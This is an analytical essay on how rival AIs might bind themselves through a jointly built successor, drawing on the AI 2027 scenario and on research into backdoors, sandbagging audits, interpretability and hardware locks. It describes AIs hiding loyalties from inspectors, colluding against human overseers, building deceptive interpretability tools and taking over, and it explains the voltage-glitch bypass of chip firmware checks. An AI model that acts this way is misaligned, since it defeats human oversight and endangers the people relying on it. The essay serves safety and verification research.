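Readers of Dai's 2009 post tested his conjecture by modeling the two approaches as games. Both start from an ordinary two-player game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

- **The program game.** This is the setting of program equilibrium, in which each program reads the other before it moves.
- **The merger game.** Each player submits a joint plan, which says what both players will do, and a fallback move for itself. If the two plans are identical, the joint machine carries them out. If they differ, each player makes its fallback move.

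Suppose both players submit the plan "both cooperate" with the fallback "defect". As with a pair of CliqueBots, each player gets 3 under the payoffs used earlier, and a player who submits a different plan gets at most 1.

The general result depends on a player's security value, which is the highest average payoff the player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. The definition has to allow random moves. Suppose one player hides a coin in one hand and the other earns 1 for guessing which hand holds it. A guesser who must announce a fixed guess in advance can guarantee nothing, while one who sees the coin first always earns 1. A guesser who chooses at random earns ½ on average against any opponent, and the hider can hold the guesser to ½ by also choosing at random. By the minimax theorem, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee itself equals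 the lowest its opponent can hold it to in every finite two-player game, so the security value equals the threat point in Tennenholtz's theorem.

By that theorem, the program game enforces the outcomes that give each player at least its security value, and the merger game enforces the same ones. A player who expected less than its security value could submit a plan that matches nothing and play its safe strategy. The players can enforce any outcome that gives each of them at least that value by both submitting the plan for it. Each plan includes a fallback that holds the other player down to its security value if the plans don't match, so neither gains by departing from the plan.

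The first version of this equivalence result had a mistake. It let each player's part of the plan include random moves, but each player randomized separately. The program game can also make both players' moves depend on the same coin toss.

The difference is large when the parties want something they cannot divide. Suppose two AIs can each claim a prize worth 10 or give way, and the prize is lost if both claim it or neither does. If each tosses its own coin to decide, each gets the prize only when it claims and the other gives way, which happens a quarter of the time, so each averages 2.5. If they use one shared coin to decide who claims, one of them always gets the prize and each averages 5.

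Two owners can use their programs to simulate a coin toss without trusting anyone to toss the coin. Each owner writes a 0 or a 1 into its program, and the programs add the two numbers. A gets the prize if the sum is even, and B gets it if the sum is odd. An owner who picks its number at random knows that the sum is equally likely to be even or odd, whatever the other owner picked. This works only if neither owner sees the other's number before choosing its own, so owners who submit at different times would need cryptography to keep the first number hidden.

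The repair was to let a joint plan in the merger game be any lottery over combinations of moves, drawn by the joint machine. The two games then have exactly the same enforceable outcomes, and Dai's conjecture holds for two players. The lottery also removes the difficulty that Powell found in disputes over indivisible things, because the machine that draws the lot also controls the prize.

The merger game questionably assumes that each player will carry out its fallback when the plans differ, even though no joint machine then exists to compel it. This assumption is harmless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is each player's best move anyway. But if the fallback is a ruinous war, a player might threaten it and then back down.

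### Handing over power without going first

The merger game leaves out the risk of transferring resources. After the joint machine exists, each AI still has to give it everything, and the AI that does so first seems vulnerable to betrayal by the other. Dai proposed programming the machine to handle this. If only one AI transfers its resources, the machine acts exactly as that AI would have acted. If both do, it carries out their agreement.

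Suppose the agreement is worth 3 to each side and carrying on without one is worth 1. The four possibilities are then:

| | B transfers | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A transfers** | The machine carries out the deal: 3 each | The machine acts as A would: 1 each |
| **A holds back** | The machine acts as B would: 1 each | Nothing changes: 1 each |

A and B each lose nothing by transferring if the other holds back, and each gain 2 if the other transfers too. Neither needs to trust the other, and the order of the transfers doesn't matter.

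A commenter on the 2009 post objected that one AI must always move first, even if both promise to replace themselves at the same moment. A's replacement can't safely depart from A's values until it has seen B make the same irrevocable change, and B's replacement has the same problem. Dai replied with the conditional machine just described. The commenter thought this confirmed the objection, since the new machine has to remain substantially the same as the old AI until the other side commits. That requirement is real, but it doesn't harm the scheme, because an AI takes no risk by handing its resources to something that will behave exactly like itself.

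It is harder to build a machine that can recognise whether B has really handed over control, including control of any resources B has hidden and any allies who still answer to B. The machine must also be able to act as A would, so it has to contain A's aims and a good part of A's methods. Because B is entitled to inspect the design, an AI with military secrets would be showing them to its enemy before the deal took effect. In *AI 2027* neither AI shows the other its workings, so the two could not use the trick in this form.

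In a simpler version, the machine would return A's resources if B did not deliver. A would have to keep running until B had finished, but the machine would not need a copy of A's mind. It would only need to act as an escrow agent, holding the resources as a neutral party holds a buyer's money until the seller hands over the house. The refund would have to leave A as strong as before, which is easy to arrange with money but much harder with datacentres whose chips have already been removed.

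Kokotajlo and colleagues instead have the converted chips enforce the treaty against whichever side breaks it, and neither ending describes the chips reverting to the victim's old AI. This makes cheating riskier for the cheater but protects the victim less, so the deal depends more on how the hardware is replaced.

### What to write into the successor

Dai first proposed a weighted average of the two AIs' goals, which turned out not to work in general. Two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gave two examples in which rational AIs would refuse to merge on those terms.

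In one example, an AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes its chosen item and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war or splitting the universe in half. A successor that adds the two scores together will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the slightly harder goal can foresee this and will not agree to the merger. It would accept a nearly even chance of getting its way, but a successor that maximises the average combined score has no reason to toss a coin, because a lottery between two outcomes is never better on average than the better outcome.

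In the other example, the AIs differ in their beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each try at the combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. On its own, each would try its combination, because the expected value of the contents is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45 per cent chance, so it values a try at 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 and leaves the safe shut. Both AIs so expect to do better by staying separate.

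Dai took this as a sign that the standard theory of rational choice, which describes individuals, is a poor guide to agents that act for groups. In practice, parents making a treaty can toss the coin before they switch the successor on, or give it a rule such as "toss a coin" or "try both combinations". Appendix P of *AI 2027* describes two forms of successor, and Dai's examples support the one bound to a treaty, because a treaty's terms can include arrangements that no average of the parents' goals would produce.

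### From a company's specification to a treaty

In Appendix P, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if you can align a superintelligence to a Spec, "you can align it to a ...". A Spec is the document in which an AI company sets out how its model should behave. In the scenario, the Spec for an early model, Agent-1, combines a few vague goals, such as "assist the user" and "don't break the law", with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. A treaty also mixes broad aims with detailed rules, so the inference is fair as far as the form of the text goes.

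Mistakes in a treaty are harder to fix than mistakes in a Spec, however. A company drafts its Spec alone and can keep retraining its models, as OpenBrain often does in Kokotajlo and colleagues' story to patch weaknesses. In the early years of the story, OpenBrain can't check whether a model has really absorbed the Spec, only whether it seems to be following it so far. The appendix assumes that somebody has since solved this problem. Even so, a treaty has two authors with opposed interests, and in the slowdown ending Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any later attempt to retrain the model, so its parents have to get the text right before they hand over.

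*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposed ban on building artificial superintelligence (ASI), shows how demanding this is. It forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI". The phrase is deliberately open-ended because nobody knows which further step would produce such a system, so someone has to decide case by case what counts as material. Other terms are exact, such as the definition in *Article II* of advanced computer chips as those made with manufacturing processes at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre generation. An inspector can apply that test without much argument, but it would miss a powerful computer built on a different principle.

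Governments read ambiguous treaty clauses in their own favour. A joint successor removes much of that problem. If it cares only about the treaty, it has no side to favour and no reason to look for loopholes, and the two AIs that might have looked for them are gone. Before giving a candidate successor any power, the parent AIs could also test it on many invented disputes and redraft the treaty wherever its answers surprised them. This is an advantage over any human court, and it supports the appendix better than the one sentence the appendix offers.

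A treaty may not cover cases that neither parent foresaw. One that divides up the stars might not mention a new source of energy, a third civilisation, or copies of minds that claim a share. The successor needs a rule for these gaps. It could permit whatever the treaty doesn't forbid, but that might let one side's human backers do something that wrecks the bargain. It could forbid whatever the treaty doesn't permit, but that might rule out something both sides would badly want. Or it could do what the parents would have agreed to, but then it still has to weigh their interests against each other, with the difficulties Dai found. Gaps need not prevent a deal, since two parties who can't predict how the successor will fill them may regard them as a fair gamble. If only one party can predict this, it can use the drafting to cheat the other.

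Amendment would be the natural remedy, but the device makes it the hardest one to use. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets humans shut it down or change how it works. Dai later argued, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, that a corrigible AI seemingly can't merge with one that is not corrigible, or not corrigible in the same way. If the White House could alter Consensus-1, the treaty would bind China's side only for as long as the White House wished. So Safer-4, which works faithfully for the Americans, has to ask them to run their datacentres on a system they can no longer correct.

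The obvious compromise is to require both sides to consent to any amendment. The successor would then have to know whose consent counts once the AIs that negotiated the treaty no longer exist. Each government might consent for its own side, but after the 2030 coup in the slowdown ending, that power would presumably pass to whoever replaced China's government. If a clause recognised only the legitimate government, the successor would have to decide which government that was.

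Kokotajlo's team has since described the opposite kind of deal. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, their new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives only in 2040, and the parties keep the deal reversible until then. They can therefore repair a bad clause, but the commitment problem remains, because either party could reverse the deal once it has grown stronger. Parties that build a joint successor accept the risk of a permanent mistake in exchange for a promise that nobody can take back, which is attractive only if they are very sure of their text.

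### Whether the successor's aims would stay fixed

Even a perfectly written treaty is useless if the joint successor gradually stops trying to uphold it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals, and act on them, for millions of years or more. Human institutions drift because their members die and new members reinterpret the founding documents. Software can be copied exactly, and error correction can keep the copies from changing.

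Suppose the successor keeps five copies of its program, and each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between checks. If the copies fail independently and the majority restores the rest at each check, the program is lost only when at least three copies fail together, which happens about once in 100,000 checks. More copies or more frequent checks would make this even rarer.

Error correction protects the program against accidents, but it does less against a change that the successor makes on purpose or a misreading that all five copies share. *AI 2027* describes drift in an AI that is supposed to watch itself. While OpenBrain trains Agent-4, the model becomes too clever for its predecessor to oversee, and the remaining hope is that copies of Agent-4 can oversee each other. They fail to, and the model's goals keep changing as training continues. A footnote adds that the copies live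 through about a decade of history in two months, which gives new ideas time to spread among them and mutate. Agent-4 was crudely trained and its makers never solved alignment, so a well-made successor would not necessarily drift too. But the example suggests that a successor should not learn on the job by the methods that made Agent-4.

The simplest protection would be to forbid the successor from changing itself. But an AI frozen in 2028 might one day face a hidden rival that had kept improving, so its makers would probably want to let it upgrade. Each new version would then have to be judged safe by the previous one.

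*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies how an agent can reason about later versions of itself that may have a very different design. Suppose an AI accepts an upgrade only if it can prove that the upgrade is safe, and that the new version will also act only on what it can prove. The old version must then establish that whatever the new one proves is true. If both use the same proof system, Löb's theorem, which also lets two DupocBots trust each other, allows this only for statements the old version can already prove. The old version therefore can't trust in advance everything its successor might prove, and it rejects even obviously harmless upgrades unless each version uses a weaker proof system than the last.

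Loosening the requirement can cause the opposite failure. An AI that must eventually carry out some task, such as dismantling a forbidden datacentre, might leave it to its next version, which it trusts to see that the job gets done. If every later version reasons the same way, the datacentre is never dismantled. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, and they had only partial solutions to the two problems.

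A real superintelligence may well settle for strong evidence instead of proof, as engineers do, but small risks add up over many upgrades. If each upgrade has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the treaty, the chance that it survives 1,000 upgrades is about 37 per cent, assuming that the errors are independent and nobody repairs them. The successor could improve those odds by having a stored copy of the original test each new version, as long as the copy could still understand what it was testing. It could also upgrade very rarely, but that would be safe only if no rival was improving faster.

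## Checking that the successor has no hidden aims

Two AIs that build a successor together can both see exactly which program goes into it, but they still have to work out what that program will do once it has power. An AI that wanted to cheat would want the successor to hide its loyalty through every test and act on it only once it controlled both countries' chips, so good behaviour before then is weak evidence that the successor has no hidden aims.

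### Why having the weights is not enough

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can run it by doing a long series of simple sums. But training sets those weights through a huge number of small adjustments that improve the network's answers, and nothing in that process sorts the weights into labelled parts, so nobody can point to the ones that make a model honest. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that researchers basically have to do psychology on such networks, by watching how they behave and running experiments on them.

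*AI 2027* assumes that this changes in November 2027, when Agent-4 comes to understand its own network and rewrites much of it as the readable code of Agent-5. Appendix N suggests how it might get there:

1. Agent-4 runs huge numbers of experiments on tiny networks and builds theories of how they work.
2. It uses the theories to find understandable programs that do the same jobs, such as recognising images. Human researchers have already worked out how a small network does addition.
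3. It finds out which of its techniques also work on larger networks.
4. It applies those techniques to itself and identifies its own important circuits.

The rewritten AI is both more readable and more capable. Ordinary training makes only small changes, so it can get stuck with a mediocre design. A designer who understands the network can make large changes, such as building in a perfect calculator where training had produced only rules of thumb for arithmetic. Superintelligences might therefore become readable in order to be more capable, even if nobody wanted to inspect them. This helps only inspectors who can understand the code. According to another footnote, humans can still read all of Agent-5's code but can't understand it.

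Two leading laboratories have lowered their ambitions for interpretability. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering networks to more practical problems. Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained on 3 December that it now favours work likely to help AI safety within 18 months.

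Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic than some in the field. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Many had concluded from an early image model that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata attributes that conclusion to flaws in the model's design and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Even if the hypothesis is right, an inspector who understands every neuron could still miss what thousands of them do together.

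### What Rice and Thompson rule out

Rice's theorem rules out a tester that could decide correctly, for every program, whether it would ever break the treaty. The theorem is sometimes taken to mean that nobody can ever verify what a program will do, but some programs can still be verified. To see why no tester works for every program, suppose one did, and it was given a program that carries out some unrelated calculation and breaks the treaty if and only if the calculation finishes. The tester's answer would reveal whether the calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation.

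The argument applies only to a tester that takes any program as input and always reaches a verdict, so it doesn't rule out a tester that may answer "don't know". The two AIs could agree to reject any design that gets this answer. They would then reject some good designs but never approve a bad one.

For a neural network, the difficulty is more often the number of possible inputs. A single pass through a network takes a fixed number of steps and always finishes, so in principle someone could try every input up to a given length. But a model that reads text in fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of just 100 fragments, and a single one of them is enough to serve as a backdoor's trigger.

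A designer who has read every line of a program still has to trust the tools that turn it into a running machine. One of these tools is the compiler, which translates the source code people write into instructions for a processor. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed that a compiler could insert hidden behaviour into the programs it translates, including new versions of itself. The behaviour would then survive even though no source code contained any trace of it.

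David A. Wheeler later developed a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. The inspector translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source code again. The second round is needed because the suspect and the unrelated compiler may produce different instructions from the same source. If the suspect has no hidden behaviour, the final result should match it bit for bit. If the unrelated compiler does not share the hidden behaviour, a match shows that the suspect does only what its source code describes.

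Two rival AIs are unusually well placed to use this method because each has tools that the other did not make. Each could build the successor from the agreed source code, and they could then compare the results. To cheat, one of them would have to get the same hidden behaviour into its rival's tools as into its own.

The comparison shows only that a program matches its source code, so an inspector still has to understand the source. In the nearest equivalent for a neural network, both sides would repeat the training with the same data and random numbers, then compare the weights. If the training is exactly repeatable, a match proves that the weights came from the agreed training process, but it doesn't show how the network will behave.

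### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A stronger limit comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two theorems about whether the bank could find out.

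The first covers any model but assumes that the bank can only question it. The bank then can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the same model without the backdoor. The proof assumes that digital signatures, which much of the internet relies on, are secure against forgery.

By the second theorem, the backdoor remains undetectable even if the bank has the complete weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. To tell the resulting model from one trained honestly, an inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe has no fast solution. For one kind of model, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular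 grids of points in many dimensions.

That belief is an assumption, and a superintelligence might find a fast method. The second theorem also doesn't cover large language models, let alone whatever Consensus-1 would be. But the two theorems do rule out a general guarantee that an efficient test will expose every backdoor in a model someone else has trained, even for quite simple models.

The parents of a joint successor have an advantage over the bank because both can take part in the training. The stronger backdoor depends on rigged random numbers, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several parties generate the numbers together, which works if at least one of them is honest. Two AIs could do this with the kind of shared coin toss used to decide who gets an indivisible prize. This works well when one party supplies only computing power. It helps much less when that party also supplies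 the expertise, because the backdoor could then be in the training method itself.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors survive further training, so retraining a model may not destroy a backdoor that nobody can find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes provably remove a backdoor without detecting it. Whether this works depends on the model's task, not on how the model was built. Suppose the correct answers follow the rule f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). To find f(x), the defender picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Because r is random, the backdoor's owner can't steer either query towards the trigger. If the model is wrong on one input in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most 0.2 per cent.

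Questions about treaties rarely have this structure. For example, nobody can combine answers about randomly chosen acts to work out whether moving a particular submarine breaks the treaty.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) is more encouraging for joint training. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, and who wants a trigger rule that the model can learn but a defender can't reconstruct. Kaneko proved that no such rule exists, because a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

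The proof does not cover an attacker who rigs the random numbers, writes to the weights directly or tailors the training inputs to the secret. Two AIs that watched each other closely could prevent the first two. But Kaneko's defender also needs examples of the trigger, and the victim of a hidden loyalty might not see one until it is betrayed.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think a superintelligence could hide things in a system it had built. In their race ending, the American government keeps copies of Agent-5 on isolated machines and has them trained to guard secrets. Agent-5 has built in subtle backdoors, and the copies use them to pass on what they learn. They don't explain in the appendix on treaties why DeepCent-2 should expect no such backdoors in the successor it designs with Agent-5.

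### How often auditors find a planted aim

Researchers have begun to measure how well people and AI systems can find hidden behaviour by planting it in models for auditors to look for. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a game between a red team and a blue team of auditors, each of three or four people. The red team trained five models. Two were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities, by doing badly on certain tests unless the question contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give any of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

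The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question did restore the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't reliably show that a model had been sandbagging. As in the work on removing backdoors, removing the behavior was easier than detecting it. But the training worked only if the demonstration came from the test on which the model was underperforming. Two AIs trying to train a hidden loyalty out of their successor wouldn't know which situation to demonstrate.

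The exercise can't give a reliable detection rate because it involved only ten models, including five from a practice game, and one blue team. But its red team closely resembled a treaty partner who means to cheat, because it deliberately built deception into the models and knew what kind of inspection to expect.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *AuditBench*, with AI auditors. They planted 14 behaviours, including a secret geopolitical loyalty, in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the copies not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

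| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model gets it to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper model gets it to continue plain text | 58.0% |

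None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Tools that do look inside raised the average success rate on the easiest targets from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but gave little or no help with harder ones. The agent often failed to use good evidence that a tool had supplied. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against models that had learned their planted behaviour from documents describing it, but it lost most of its advantage against models that had learned the behaviour from examples and then received the stronger training against confession.

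These rates probably overstate how well auditors would do with a real successor. The agent knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, so it couldn't repeat the blue team's mistake of flagging a model that had none. Many of the behaviours, such as flattery, also appeared in ordinary conversation. A loyalty that affected the successor's behaviour only after it took control would leave much less evidence to find. The targets in both exercises, and the AI auditor in AuditBench, were far weaker than today's best models. Nobody knows whether auditors or targets gain more as models improve. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in January 2026 that the company's pre-release checks can catch a model trained to sabotage it overtly, which is easier than finding a hidden loyalty.

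Newer tools read a model's internal activity more directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to translate this activity into English and another to reconstruct the activity from the English alone. The pair received a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the translations revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This would matter in a treaty because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. But the training doesn't directly reward truthful translations, and both translators begin as copies of the model under inspection, so a treaty partner could reasonably object to relying on them.

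Demand for such tools is growing because overseers have less written reasoning to read. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translated activity, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

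### What a machine-checked proof can add

A mathematical proof covers every input, including triggers no auditor would think to try. Proofs about large programs used to take too much work to be practical, but this is changing quickly. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making formal verification of software feasible at a much larger scale, and AI agents wrote most of the long Lean proofs of Duclaux and colleagues.

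One side can check a proof without trusting the side that supplied it, as with the proofs that DupocBot searches for. The checking program can be short, so each AI could write its own and run it on its own machines.

However, a proof establishes only the property that is formally stated. Engineers could write "the successor never sends a launch command without codes from both countries" in formal logic, because it refers to definite messages and codes. They could then prove it of the software that sends the commands, but the theorem would still hold if the successor persuaded an officer to launch a missile by hand. "The successor wants to uphold the treaty" is closer to what both sides need to know, but nobody knows how to write that as a formula about a program.

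Treaty terms also differ in whether they can be stated in a theorem. The draft ban on superintelligence defines advanced chips exactly enough for this, but its clause on "material" advances is too open-ended.

The two AIs could still use proof to limit the damage. They might place a network that neither fully understands inside a small program that blocks a list of forbidden actions, and prove that the program always blocks them. Both could then be sure that the network couldn't take those actions, whatever its aims. But a superintelligent network that wanted to break the treaty would look for something harmful that wasn't on the list.

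Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what both sides think it means. Specialists misjudged a program of half a dozen lines until Duclaux and colleagues corrected them. A side that wanted to cheat might propose a property that sounded right but left a gap, rather than offer a false proof.

### When one designer is much cleverer than the other

The race ending may involve a very wide gap in ability between the two AIs. In early 2028 DeepCent-2 is mildly superhuman. By the middle of the year Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field. Its copies think about 200 times as fast as a person, so for them a century has passed in six months. The two AIs design Consensus-1 together in 2029, and Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say whether DeepCent-2 has caught up by then.

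Elsewhere in the story, weaker inspectors do badly. Older models read most of Agent-4's research but understand only some of it and notice only some of its lies. Agent-2 later does most of the monitoring of Agent-5, though it is "woefully outclassed". OpenBrain can't make the monitors smarter, because Agent-3 doesn't understand the techniques well enough, and asking Agent-4 or Agent-5 to apply them would mean trusting the models being monitored. DeepCent-2 would have the same problem if Agent-5 offered to improve its inspection tools.

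To protect itself, the weaker AI can insist on proofs, which are much easier to check than to find. It can also veto any part of the design that it doesn't understand, or design the successor itself and let the stronger AI check it. The last two options would probably produce a less capable successor, but both sides might accept that if the successor could still outmatch any rival that either had hidden.

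If the cryptographic assumption behind undetectable backdoors holds, no efficient inspector can find one, however clever it is, while planting one takes much less ability. The stronger AI would therefore have as much to fear from these backdoors as the weaker one. But if only the stronger AI had discovered how to break the assumption, it could find its rival's backdoors and still hide its own.

There is some evidence that a less capable system can learn auditing. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with planted behaviours until it matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6, scoring 72.7 for audit quality against 68.0 for Opus. In earlier attempts, Haiku had learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established, and the final version needed practice on harmless models to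 keep false alarms rare. However, the experiment compares two auditors on the same targets and doesn't show that either could catch a target much cleverer than itself.

The weaker AI also doesn't need certainty. Suppose an honest deal is worth 3 to it, carrying on without one is worth 1, and a successor with a hidden loyalty to its rival is worth 0. If p is the chance that the successor is honest, the deal is worth 3p on average, so the weaker AI should accept when p is above one third. If carrying on were worth 2.7, it would need p to be above 90 per cent. An AI that expects to lose a war can therefore accept a deal after quite a poor inspection. Its stronger rival needs more assurance because it has a better alternative, but it is also better at inspecting. This makes a deal easier to reach, though it leaves the weaker side exposed to the kind of cheating it is least able to detect.

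### What the human monitors can see

The governments in the race ending face a far wider gap, and they don't know that they have been left out of the bargain. Nothing in the story suggests that monitoring of the chip swap fails. International inspectors could truthfully report that America had removed the chips running Agent-5 and that the new ones were running Consensus-1. Their reports would identify the AI in charge without revealing that it wants what its two parents wanted.

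To learn more, the humans would need an interpretability tool that can read the AI's aims. According to a footnote, Agent-5 has already built them one that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Testing the tool on other models therefore only increases the humans' confidence in it.

Approval by both AIs doesn't show that a design is safe for the people relying on them. As rivals, each may have a reason to expose the other's tricks, but they also have a common interest against those people. Wheeler's method has a similar weakness, since it fails if both compilers have the same backdoor.

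Watching Consensus-1 after the swap doesn't help either. It waits unusually long before it turns on the humans, and in the meantime it cures most diseases and ends poverty. A faithful AI and a patient deceiver would behave the same way during that time, so the good behavior isn't evidence of faithfulness, even though people grow more confident with every week that passes without treachery. Someone who thought at the start that Consensus-1 was equally likely to be either one should still have thought so just before the betrayal.

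Human investigators already rely on AI to read evidence about AI. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and was still unsure whether its AI was telling the truth about the agents.

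In the slowdown ending, both governments can inspect the same chips, but only the White House has an honest AI to tell it what the treaty really contains. A government therefore has to check that its own AI is honest before the AI negotiates. In the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues place humans' last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, more than a year before the chip-replacement ceremony.

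## Chips that run only the approved AI

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the new chips can run only Consensus-1. Without that restriction, either side could approve Consensus-1's design and still load its old AI onto the new machines a year later. Engineers already use most of the techniques such a lock would need, but mainly to protect a chip's users from outsiders, whereas a treaty lock would have to work against the chip's owner.

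### How a chip could refuse every other model

The lock would depend on digital signatures. Someone with a private key can sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. With signatures and a few other standard techniques, a chip could admit a single model:

1. The factory builds a public key into the chip's wiring, where no software can change it. Engineers call this a root of trust, because every later check relies on it.
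2. When the chip starts up, fixed circuits check the signature on its firmware, the basic software that operates the chip. The chip won't start unless the holder of the private key has signed the firmware. It also rejects older versions, which might have known flaws.
3. The firmware contains a hash of the successor's weights. A hash is a short number that serves as a fingerprint. Changing even one weight changes it, and nobody knows a practical way to find different weights with the same hash.
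4. When someone loads a model, the firmware computes the hash of its weights. It runs the model only if the two hashes match, and then blocks any change to the weights.
5. The other side can ask what the chip is running by sending it a new random number. The chip signs a report containing this number and the hash, using a private key of its own that never leaves the chip. This is attestation. The random number shows that the owner isn't replaying an old report.
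6. If sensors detect someone breaking into the package, the chip erases its private key and can no longer sign reports. It could also destroy its own circuits.

Some of this technology is already on the market. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys fused in at the factory, checks the signature on its firmware and can attest to its state. Nvidia designed these features for cloud customers who share machines, and they don't protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. As of April 2026, they also didn't cover work spread over several chips, as a superintelligence's would be. The manufacturer signs the firmware, so the manufacturer decides what the chip accepts.

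An attacker with physical access to a chip can sometimes get past the firmware check. In the most common method, described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check several times.

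### Every model looks like matrix multiplication

The lock has to work while the model is loading, because the chip's later activity reveals little about which model is running. A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions. If a unit receives the inputs 2 and 5 and has weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the chip computes 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.1. Agent-5, Consensus-1 and a weather forecast would all use this operation, with different numbers. A large model is also split across many chips. Each chip holds only some of the weights and, viewed alone, may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

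Each chip would therefore need a hash for its own share of the weights. It would also have to restrict which programs it runs, because the owner could otherwise use a permitted program for multiplying matrices and supply the old AI's weights as ordinary data. Encrypting the data that travels between chips would make it harder to insert such data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that encrypting all the traffic between neighbouring H100s would take about 3 per cent of their computing power, and encrypting all the traffic to their memory about 11 per cent.

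Chips that run only Consensus-1 can't simulate a new drug or train a better successor, because those jobs use the same arithmetic as a forbidden AI. For such work, Consensus-1 would need other chips with looser restrictions, or the authority to approve programs itself.

Signatures make it easy to build a looser lock that would accept any of the "treaty-compliant AIs" in the slowdown ending. The chip only has to check that the holder of the right key has signed the AI's hash, not whether the AI complies with the treaty. The hard parts are deciding who holds the key and stopping the chip's owner from bypassing the check. Engineers have proposed or built three kinds of chip that handle these problems differently.

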